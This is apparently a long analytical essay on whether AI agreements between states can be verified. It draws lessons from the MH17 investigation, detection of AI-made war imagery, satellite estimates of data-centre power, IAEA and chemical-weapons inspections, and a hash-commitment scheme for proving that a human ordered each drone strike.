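| A video of a Buk with a missile missing came from a town under Ukrainian control, as an address on a billboard showed | Landmarks in the video, and photographs of the billboard by a resident and visiting journalists | The site was in separatist-held Luhansk, and the billboard's text was different |
| MH17 turned sharply off course before the missile hit | The Dutch Safety Board's preliminary report | The aircraft had flown a different course, without that turn |
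| Radar showed a Ukrainian fighter nearby | The opinions of radar specialists | The signals probably came from falling wreckage |
| Satellite images showed Ukrainian Buks on the move on 17 July | Other satellite images of the same places | The Russian images had false dates |

Bellingcat tested the satellite images in two ways. Its *Forensic analysis of satellite images* (2015) examined the files and concluded that somebody had altered them with Adobe Photoshop, but image specialists disputed the method. The second test was much more convincing. Bellingcat used donations from readers to buy a picture of one of the Ukrainian bases from DigitalGlobe, an American company. DigitalGlobe's satellite had passed over at 11:08 on 17 July, within 36 minutes of the time printed on the Russian image.

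Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) lists five discrepancies. A Buk that had supposedly left the base was still in its usual place in the DigitalGlobe picture. Patches of worn grass in the Russian images matched a Google Earth picture from 30 May but had gone by 2 July. The Russian image dated 14 July showed a gap in the vegetation that also appeared in a picture from 19 June but not in the one from 30 May. The Russian images were therefore taken between 30 May and 2 July. Dutch investigators later reached the same conclusion using European Space Agency images and weather records.

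The Russian ministry also changed its account. In 2014 it said the radar signals came from a fighter, and in 2016 it said they came from wreckage. It first treated the Luhansk video as real footage from another town, but in September 2018 its spokesman said the videos of the Buk's journey were fabrications (TASS, *Russia presents audio recording proving Ukraine's complicity in MH17 tragedy*). One of its arguments concerned the lighting on the truck that carried the Buk, but Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, replied that officials had misread the shadows (UNIAN, *Bellingcat founder*). The Netherlands Forensic Institute examined the disputed images and found no sign of manipulation.

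At the end of 2019, Russia made a more specific claim to the European Court of Human Rights about a YouTube video of a Buk driving through Snizhne, close to the suspected launch site. The file's encoding date was 16 July, so Russia argued that the video was older than the crash and could not show the weapon responsible.

Bellingcat's *A Post Mortem Of Russia's Claim* (2020) traced the date to a programming error. The video format counts time from the start of 1904, while modern servers count from the start of 1970. Those dates are 24,107 days apart, but the conversion software that YouTube used added only 24,106, so it dated every video a day early. Christo Grozev, an investigator at Bellingcat, had found the discrepancy on 18 July 2014 by uploading a test video and downloading it again. Russia had read the date in the file correctly but had not checked whether it was accurate.

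### How the Dutch court treated claims of fabrication

Dutch prosecutors charged four men who had held posts in the separatist forces. In November 2022, the District Court of The Hague convicted three of them of murder and acquitted the fourth, Oleg Pulatov. The court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) explains why the judges were certain that a Buk missile had come from a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi.

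A resident of Torez photographed a smoke trail from his balcony, and someone in Snizhne photographed one from a block of flats. The lines of sight crossed slightly west of Pervomaiskyi. Forensic examiners checked the first photographer's camera and memory card, and meteorologists checked the time. Satellite images showed that a burnt-looking patch and tracks more than three metres wide had appeared in the field between 16 and 20 July. In intercepted calls, separatists discussed moving a Buk to "Pervomaiske", and phone mast records placed their phones along the route where other people had filmed it. A separatist fighter testified that he had seen the launch. Investigators also recovered a fragment from a crew member's body. The fragment had part of the bow-tie shape found only in one type of Buk warhead.

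Some claims of manipulation could be tested more precisely than others. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Status of the investigation and position on the progress of the trial* (2020) quotes a forensic speech specialist who said that an authenticity test needs a specific hypothesis about what was changed and, where possible, the original recording. A Malaysian analyst had called the intercepted calls fake after studying edited excerpts on YouTube, without access to the originals. A speaker on one of the calls he rejected had confirmed to a journalist that it was real. Prosecutors took the Snizhne claim more seriously because it was specific, and asked for a new expert examination. The examiners found no evidence of manipulation.

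Nobody could use that method to test the sweeping claim that all the evidence was false. The judges answered it by pointing to the variety of the evidence and how soon much of it had appeared. They found it "inconceivable" that anyone could have forged so many kinds of material, made them all agree and left no trace.

Pulatov said that the separatists had staged the calls to make Ukrainians listening in believe they had a working Buk. Examining the recordings could not refute this, since a recording of a staged call is still authentic. The judges rejected his claim because the other evidence showed that a working Buk had been there.

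The judges also had to decide how much to trust Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, which said the missile came from a different village. Russian authorities had repeatedly presented material that proved to be forged or showed signs of tampering, and the judges gave the company's claims less weight as a result. They still considered its calculations, but rejected them because other experts could not reproduce them. This approach seems right, because a source with a record of forgery can still be correct, but others must be able to check its work.

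Russia objected that the United States had refused to let the judges see its satellite images from the day of the crash, and that Ukraine had not provided radar data (Sputnik, 2022). The complaint about the images has some merit, since an undisclosed image might have contradicted the verdict. But the judges had not relied on those images, and Russia had its own record of withholding evidence. In *Reaction JIT to press conference of Russian Ministry of Defense* (2018), the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service said that Russia had not answered questions about numbers on recovered missile parts.

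The European Court of Human Rights later found that Russia had disclosed inaccurate and fabricated information. In July 2025, almost eleven years after the crash, the court held Russia responsible for the deaths (Government of the Netherlands, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2025). A government deciding how to respond to an AI incident would want an answer much sooner.

### What independence means

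The Dutch judges' argument depends on the items being independent. Two items are independent if finding one would not change the chance of finding the other, both when the claim is known to be true and when it is known to be false. An inspector can then multiply their likelihood ratios.

The third government gives State A's accusation a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose State A has three items of evidence, each of which would turn up in 90% of true cases and 30% of false ones, giving it a likelihood ratio of 3. If the items are independent, their combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the odds to 3 to 1 and the chance to 75%.

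But if one forger could have made all three items, and both the forger and a true case would produce either all three or none, the second and third items add no information. The ratio stays at 3 and the chance at 25%.

The government usually will not know whether one forger could have made the set. The middle column of the table assumes a 10% chance that a single party controlled every item.

| Number of items | Certainly independent | 10% chance of a single controller | Certainly one controller |
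|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 68% | 25% |

In the middle column, more items of the same kind would not raise the figure above 68%, because a single party would have made the whole set in nearly all the remaining false cases with a complete set. The government would do better to look for a source that the suspected forger cannot reach. If that cut the chance that one party controls all the items from 10% to 1%, three items would raise the figure to 73%.

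A thousand reposts of one video therefore count as one item. State A's screen recording and router log also count as one, because A's grid operator could have made both. The MH17 evidence came from more independent sources. Ukraine's security service supplied the intercepted calls and had an obvious interest in the result, but it would also have needed control of residents' cameras, satellite archives and the metal in a victim's body to forge the whole case.

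Pieces of evidence can also depend on each other when none is forged. If two analysts use the same mislabelled map to locate a video, their agreement comes from the map's error and does not confirm the location.

### Sources that are hard to forge together

Images from satellite companies with different owners are good corroboration, because a forger who controls one company's archive cannot change another's. But companies in the same country may answer to the same government. During the 2026 war, Planet Labs extended its delay on high-resolution images of Iran, the Gulf states and allied bases from four days to two weeks, and its competitor Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases, according to The Decoder. Both companies are American, so Vantor could not make up for Planet Labs' delay. An inspector would want access to at least one operator outside both parties' alliances.

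Seismic stations in several countries, such as those in the test-ban network, are hard to deceive all at once. Radio records resist some kinds of forgery but not others. Hobbyists around the world run receivers that log the positions aircraft transmit, and nobody could quietly edit all their logs. But someone who transmits a false position can deceive every receiver in range, because the receivers, though independent of each other, all depend on the same transmitter.

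When material is archived before a dispute, nobody yet knows what to forge. The precursor samples that the OPCW had kept since 2014 had this advantage, and so did the picture of the Ukrainian base that Google Earth stored on 30 May 2014, seven weeks before MH17 was hit. An archive is less useful if its owner can replace old entries unnoticed, so it is better for several organisations to hold copies.

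Physical debris is hard to fake but fairly easy to plant. The Dutch judges therefore relied on fragments from victims' bodies or pieces wedged in the wreckage, which had to have come from the weapon, and not on loose pieces lying in a field.

In the grid case, these sources would help only if the intrusion had physical effects. If it caused a blackout, satellites could record dark streets, and websites hosted in the area might go offline. This evidence would confirm the blackout but wouldn't show that an AI system in B caused it. An intruder who only looked around the network might leave nothing for outsiders to find.

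### AI-made imagery in the wars of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, investigators have exposed many AI-made images and have also confirmed that some images dismissed as fake were genuine. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, and Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts called the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*).

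Two months later, a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of bloody streets in Tehran and said it showed the killing of protesters in January. Fact-checkers at the BBC and Full Fact identified it as fake. The killings had happened, but little genuine footage had left the country, partly because guards searched phones at checkpoints. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake helped the Iranian government dismiss real evidence of the killings.

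Speed was a problem in both years. During the fighting between Israel and Iran, journalists matched videos of strikes to damage in satellite images. EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* estimates that there are about 30 minutes to find eyewitness footage before old and unrelated videos swamp it. Detectors can flag some fakes in that time, with the error rates already described, but finding a second recording usually takes longer.

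Forgers have also begun to fake corroboration. Taipei Times (2026) describes accounts that pose as open-source investigators, so a reader may see several apparent experts confirm a fake that they all got from one place. Established news organisations can create the same false impression by accident. The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral* reports that an Iranian photographer fed unlabelled images from a Revolutionary Guards platform into the supply chain for news photographs. Those affected included Der Spiegel, Die Zeit, Stern and other German outlets. Because the images came through the same supplier, finding one in three respected magazines would have added little to the evidence that it was authentic.

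Nobody knows what share of fakes investigators caught, because undetected fakes aren't counted. The cases they solved also tended to involve streets, buildings and military bases, which other people had photographed. Investigators would have far less to compare with a forged log from a data centre.

### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

The buildings that house AI systems are much easier to observe. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation finds and measures large AI data centres. Its researchers start with news reports and company announcements, then search satellite images for a combination of outdoor or rooftop cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Images taken over time show when workers clear the land, put on the roofs and finish construction.

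The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of computing power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the usual industry formula.

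Most estimates are less exact. The researchers expect 80% of their estimates of computing equipment's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They once put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook one type of cooler for another.

For a site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI and Oracle, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Epoch assumes by default that a building draws 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment, which leaves 105 megawatts for the equipment. If each chip draws 1,200 watts, and servers and networks multiply this by 1.74, the building has enough power for about 50,000 chips. Purchases provide another check, since Epoch estimates which companies own which chips and assumes that a chip enters service about three months after its sale.

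The six Abilene sources help catch honest mistakes, but not all of them are independent of the host. A company that wanted to hide capacity could understate it in both a permit and a press release. It would have more trouble hiding the coolers and the substation, though some designs nearly hide them. Standard Amazon buildings, for example, have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

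Coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing, and some governments publish no permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China. Outsiders can therefore study sites in less open countries, but probably with fewer documents to compare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes it harder for a second team to repeat the work.

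Open sources could reveal a very large undeclared data centre, or show that a host had kept building after promising to stop. They reveal much less about how a data centre is used. AI companies rent computing from other firms under contracts that are often secret, so even a perfect estimate of a building's power may not identify the customer. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a model to find weaknesses in electricity grids, training one to translate novels, or answering questions from the public.

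## What inspectors on site can establish

Inspectors who enter a data centre can count the chips, measure the current in the power cables with a clamp meter, and take a disk out of a machine they picked themselves. Such visits count against premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that inspectors can check AI agreements only through digital evidence. How much inspectors could establish on these visits depends on what the agreement limits, as nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have found.

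### What presence adds

Suppose a host declares 100 cylinders of enriched uranium but has secretly emptied ten of them. Its ledgers agree with each other, and on a guided tour it would show inspectors only full cylinders. If inspectors instead choose 20 cylinders at random, they have a 90% chance of picking at least one empty one.

Inspectors also take their own measurements. They can weigh a cylinder and use a gamma detector to check for uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which gives off gamma rays of a known energy. To pass both checks, the host would have to refill the ten cylinders with something that has the right weight and gives off the right gamma rays, and the obvious candidate is enriched uranium. Faking the contents could therefore cost the host as much as obeying the rule, far more than editing a ledger.

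The detector's readings are still digital data, and a host can try to tamper with the instrument. But the inspectors know where the readings came from because they took the measurements themselves.

### How the IAEA accounts for uranium

States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) lists what such a state must provide: accounting reports on its nuclear material, design information for each facility, and access for inspectors to verify both. The state must now send design information as soon as it decides to build a facility. The older rule let it wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when most of the pipes would already be in place.

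Inspectors compare the plant's records with what they measure. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280. The books should show 520 kilograms. If inspectors measure 512, 8 kilograms appear to be missing, but no measurement is exact. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 kilograms, an honest plant would show a shortfall that large only about once in 260 years, so inspectors have reason to ask the host for an explanation. If the standard deviation is 8 kilograms, an honest plant would show it about one year in six. A patient host can therefore hide small thefts in the measurement error of a large plant.

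Between visits, seals and signed camera images maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that would reveal any change to an item or site. If the seal on a cylinder is intact, inspectors can rely on last month's measurement. For highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb might need.

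Accounting covers only the material that a host has declared. To look for undeclared material, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which measure the isotopes in single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5% and the cloth picks up particles enriched to 20%, the declaration is incomplete or the particles came from elsewhere. Some particles found in Iran had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

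Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to places where the host has declared no nuclear material. Iran applied it provisionally until February 2021. Crisis Group records that, under an agreement reached on 26 August 2020, inspectors took samples at one of two sites that concerned them and were due to visit the other later in September. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) reports that samples taken from three sites in 2019 and 2020 pointed to nuclear material and contaminated equipment from work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. The particles had lasted more than fifteen years, and the agency judged Iran's explanations for them not technically credible. Inspectors thought Iran might have moved the equipment in late 2003 and early 2004, but they couldn't tell from the samples where it had gone. The agency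 found no credible sign of a weapons programme still under way.

### How the agency lost track of Iran's uranium

In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made after that, according to its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors could count every centrifuge that Iran showed them, but they would have no production record to compare with the total.

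The agency could still measure the uranium. By 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The full estimated stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran's foreign minister wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 13 June that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The IAEA replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

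The IAEA had not inspected a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June, although inspectors had planned to visit the next day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

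Attempts to resume inspections have repeatedly stalled. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had visited many of the sites the bombing had missed. The next day, Iran ended the agreement on procedures it had signed in September. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026. In June, after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, Reuters (2026) reported in *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* that inspections would go ahead. But Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant.

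In the meantime the agency has relied on commercial satellite images, from which it has learned little about the uranium. In early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium. Rauf estimates that a typical cylinder for such material is about a metre long and 12 centimetres across, and that the 60% stock would need at least 16 of them. A van could carry several. The vehicles might have been removing uranium or delivering cement.

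Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is also hard to interpret. It told the agency that talks could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks, and it objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. They also insisted that safeguards obligations are "not negotiable" (Farrey, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). They are probably right about the law, but the refusal is weak evidence that Iran is building a bomb. Its likelihood ratio is not far above 1, because a country with no weapons programme would still want to hide its uranium if it feared being bombed.

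If inspectors return, they can start from the agency's records from late May and early June 2025, which include a count of tagged cylinders by quantity and enrichment. If every cylinder turned up intact, inspectors could measure the contents and largely restore their knowledge of the stock. But Rauf expects them to face rubble, unexploded bombs and uranium compounds that the strikes scattered. Suppose they recovered all but 42 kilograms, or one significant quantity, of the 60% uranium. Iran could say, perhaps truthfully, that the missing material was dust in a collapsed hall.

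A government can restore inspectors' access if it chooses to. Farrey's *Syria* (2026), a British statement to the agency's board, credits Syria's new authorities with significant steps on nuclear questions that had been unresolved for fifteen years.

### The challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

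A state requesting an inspection must describe its concern and supply the information behind it. The inspection team may not include nationals of the requesting or inspected state, though the requesting state can propose an observer. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets time limits that run from the team's arrival at an agreed point of entry.

| Hours from arrival | Latest point at which each step must happen |
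|---|---|
| −12 | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another that encloses all of it |
| 36 | The host brings the team to the perimeter |
| 108 | The host lets the team inside |

With the minimum notice, a host can keep inspectors outside for five days after it learns the location. Once they reach the perimeter, the inspectors can film the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people or departing personal passenger cars. A host could still smuggle out a flask of nerve agent in someone's coat, but it would struggle to remove a production line, and traces would remain in the soil and drains.

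Inside the site, inspectors work under managed access, which means agreed limits that protect the host's unrelated secrets. The host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment with shrouds and log off its computers. It may allow samples to be tested only for the presence of banned chemicals or their breakdown products, so the laboratory learns nothing about a commercial recipe. It may also restrict inspectors to an agreed number of buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones.

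In return, the host has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift one corner of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If a covered tank is supposed to hold fuel, for example, a partial view could be enough to show that no pipes connect it to a reactor.

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have asked the OPCW for other missions, in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. The OPCW notes that the convention's drafters had a different security and political environment in mind.

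The procedure itself gives a government reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. Supplying the information behind a suspicion might expose an informant. If the team found nothing after five days, the host would claim innocence and could request an inspection in return. Inviting the OPCW to the site of a poisoning is easier, because the suspect doesn't have to let inspectors in. Britain did this in 2018 after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

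Many members have also not made the arrangements needed for a quick inspection. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named a point of entry, and 107 had given no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use.

The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some host states from cheating, but this is hard to assess because nobody has ever used the right to request one. The convention has achieved a great deal without them. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* records that by 2023 the OPCW had completed the disarmament of all declared stockpiles. Challenge inspections, however, were meant for undeclared stockpiles.

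### Information barriers

Managed access does not work when the object under inspection is the secret. An inspector could measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a nuclear warhead, but a detailed reading would reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the full measurement but displays only an agreed conclusion.

In a simple version, a detector and a computer sit in a sealed box next to the container. The computer checks whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium and whether there is more than an agreed amount. A green light comes on if both are true, and a red light if not. The inspector sees neither the mass nor the spectrum. But he has to trust the box, which is difficult to authenticate because the host supplied it.

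In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in which no computer ever holds the secret. Their detectors count the neutrons that pass through the warhead at many points. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point and 700 at another. Before the test, out of the inspector's sight, the host preloads each detector with the counts it needs to reach 1,000, which means 700 at the first point and 300 at the second. If the object matches a genuine warhead, every detector reads 1,000 after the test, and the inspector learns only that it matches. A fake that let 400 neutrons through at the first point would produce a reading of 1,100 there.

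A host might load the detectors to suit the fake instead. The host therefore has to prepare two sets, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the object in question and which to use on a warhead from a missile in service, which both sides accept as genuine. If one set suits a fake, the inspector has an even chance of using it on the genuine warhead and getting the wrong total. Over five rounds with fresh sets, the host would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

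An inspector could in principle examine a secret AI model in a similar way, using a program that reads the model and reports only whether it meets a rule. But the warhead method depends on having the object in the room. A host could submit a compliant model to the program and run a different one elsewhere, unless something tied the tested model to the one in use.

### How many agreements have inspectors

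Inspection on this scale is unusual. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by form of oversight. From strongest to weakest, the categories were independent checks of what states report, reliance on states' own reports, consultation only, and no oversight. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

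The figures come from a two-day research workshop at Uppsala University and are best read as approximate. The researchers counted agreements, so a treaty covering thousands of missiles has the same weight as a minor one. The 40% is therefore not a share of "all regulated weapons", although one headline presents it that way.

Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a political choice. The count alone can't establish that, since some of these agreements may cover things that were hard to inspect. Both explanations seem to apply to the Biological Weapons Convention. It has no formal inspections, and the United States rejected one proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Soviet Union, a party to the convention, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Insider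 information matters even where inspectors have strong powers. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA's inspections followed.

### Chips, buildings and model weights

AI companies would object to inspectors for similar reasons, but much of what they own is easy to count. A large AI system needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and enough power to run them. Inspectors can read serial numbers, seal server cabinets and measure the current in a cable.

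The AI system itself is a file of weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it can do. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, or could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

| Object | Can inspectors count it? | What a secret stock takes | What it leaves behind |
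|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Ore and an enrichment plant | Particles that can last for years |
| Nerve agent | Yes | Precursors and a laboratory | Impurities and breakdown products |
| AI chips | Yes, by serial number | Undeclared purchases | Heat and power use, but no lasting record of the work |
| Data centres and power lines | Yes, partly from orbit | Months of construction | The structures themselves |
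| Model weights and code | No | A disk and a few minutes | Possibly nothing |

Uranium accounting works because material that leaves one place is missing from it. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so an inventory of models would still balance after any number of thefts. Uranium also sheds particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces, but weights leave no similar residue on a server to show which model ran there. A careless host may leave a log entry or a deleted file that a specialist can recover, but hosts can prevent this by editing the log and shredding the disk.

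Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors under the START I treaty stayed at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a forbidden item. Guards at the gate of a data centre could check for server cabinets in the same way, but not for memory cards. A hidden copy of a model still needs chips to run, and it needs a great many to serve millions of users or run thousands of agents. Inspectors who know where the chips are can therefore limit secret models indirectly.

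### What follows for an AI inspectorate

Inspectors can verify far more under an agreement that limits chips, sites or electrical power than under one that forbids a host from possessing a certain model. Suppose a host registers 10,000 servers and later moves 2% of them to a secret site. If inspectors look for 150 of the registered servers, chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

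Chip registration should begin early. If a host acquired chips before anyone kept a list, inspectors could count the chips they were shown but would not know how many there were in total, as with the centrifuges Iran made after 2022. Manufacturers' sales records would reduce this uncertainty, more for some countries than for others.

A five-day wait would be tolerable if inspectors were looking for a hall full of servers, but it would give the host time to alter or delete files. To shorten the wait, inspectors could live near the largest sites, as they did under START I. The agreement could also require the host to preserve its disks and logs from the moment it receives notice, much as a chemical site has to start recording vehicles before inspectors reach it. A dishonest host could ignore this duty, but inspectors living nearby might enter the building within hours.

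Managed access would need different limits in a data centre than in a chemical plant. The host of a chemical inspection can log off its computers because inspectors are mainly interested in the tanks, but inspectors in a data centre would be there to examine the computers. The two sides would have to agree beforehand what the host must let inspectors learn from the computers, and find something like an information barrier to keep everything else hidden.

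Frequent routine visits would make a request for access seem less like an accusation, and would ensure that visas and equipment were ready before a crisis. They would also give a rival precise knowledge of buildings it might want to bomb. Satellites already show where most large data centres are, so a host may have less to lose than Iran did, except at sites it has concealed.

Premise 1 is false for limits on hardware but mostly true for rules about what a model contains or does, since even an inspector on site has to read a file to check them. Physical access still makes that file better evidence. In the grid case, State A can invite inspectors to its own control network without B's consent, and they could take the router instead of accepting a copy of its log. At B's data centre, they could remove the disks from the machines that the log identifies. If B had already replaced those disks,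 the inspectors wouldn't get the data, but B would have to explain why the serial numbers no longer matched its declaration.

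## Proving that a human ordered an attack

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person intervening. A ban on such weapons is hard to verify by inspection because the same drone can often attack under remote control or on its own, and the difference may be a single software setting. Inspectors could count every drone the host country owns without learning whether it will use them autonomously.

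The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armed forces would not let foreigners read the software that controls their weapons. Altmann adds in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that a country that did allow this could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and are unlikely to give them up.

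In *Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes a narrower inspection. The host would keep most of the drone's software secret, and inspectors would assume that the secret part contained AI. They would examine only the part that releases the weapon and trace where its instructions come from. If an instruction could come from the secret part, AI might be giving it. Inspectors would also keep a hash of the approved code so that they could detect changes on a later visit.

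This is less intrusive, but it only shows how a command reaches the weapon. If the command arrives by radio from a control station, a person or a program may have sent it. The host could also change the code after a visit and restore it before the next one. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after each attack who had ordered it, instead of trying to show beforehand what a drone could do.

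### The glass-box scheme

The treaty would still allow remotely operated weapons, but a person would have to select each target and order each attack. A supervisor with the power to interrupt a machine's decision would not be enough, except for some defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people react too slowly. To show that it had obeyed, the host would follow these steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could come from physical keys that the two must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work.
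2. When the operator orders the attack, a device at the control station computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a glass box, because its design is open to everybody.
3. A second glass box on the weapon detects the launch. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. The control station sends its hash and time to the weapon's box immediately after the attack, which shows that the two were in contact.
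5. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes and times from both boxes and check that nobody has tampered with the boxes. The host keeps the records themselves.
6. Months later, the inspectors ask for the records of certain attacks, which they pick at random or because of a complaint. They hash what they receive and compare the results with the hashes they already hold.

The glass boxes use hashes as commitments. Commitments also let two people toss a coin by telephone. Anna writes down "heads" or "tails" with a long random number and reads out the hash. Ben makes his guess, and then Anna reveals what she wrote. Ben can't work out Anna's choice from the hash, and she can't change it after hearing his guess.

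The order of events matters just as much in the glass-box scheme. A host that fires on a truck in the afternoon may not learn until evening that the truck was carrying refugees. By then it has committed to the video its operator saw, so it cannot substitute one that shows soldiers. It also does not know which attacks the inspectors will ask about.

A dishonest host might commit to two versions of the same attack and later reveal the more convenient one. The weapon's box can prevent this by accepting only one hash from the control station for each launch.

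### One attack, second by second

Suppose State B has joined such a treaty, and one of its drones fires a missile at a truck in State A. The usual type of hash has 64 characters, but this example shortens each one to four.

| Time | Event | What the boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:31 | The control station's record of the attack begins | Nothing yet |
| 14:02:10 | The operator selects the truck on the screen | Nothing yet |
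| 14:02:31 | The operator orders the attack | Control station: hash 7c19, with the time |
| 14:02:33 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone: hash e40b, with the time |
| 14:02:34 | The control station's hash reaches the drone | Drone: 7c19 and its time, 14:02:31 |

Inspectors collect the hashes in May. In September, A complains that the drone attacked on its own, and the inspectors ask B for both records. If B's files produce the hashes 7c19 and e40b, they are the files that existed at the time of the attack.

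If the control station's file produces 2a85 instead, it has changed since 14:02:31. The inspectors cannot tell from the hash what changed, or whether anyone changed it deliberately. One damaged bit on an ageing disk would change the hash, as would replacing the end of the video, so an honest host should keep several copies.

If B cannot produce the file, the hash still shows that the control station recorded an order at 14:02:31. B may have destroyed an incriminating record, or the file may have been lost when A shelled the control station in June. The treaty could make the second explanation less plausible by requiring the host to store an encrypted copy at another site within hours.

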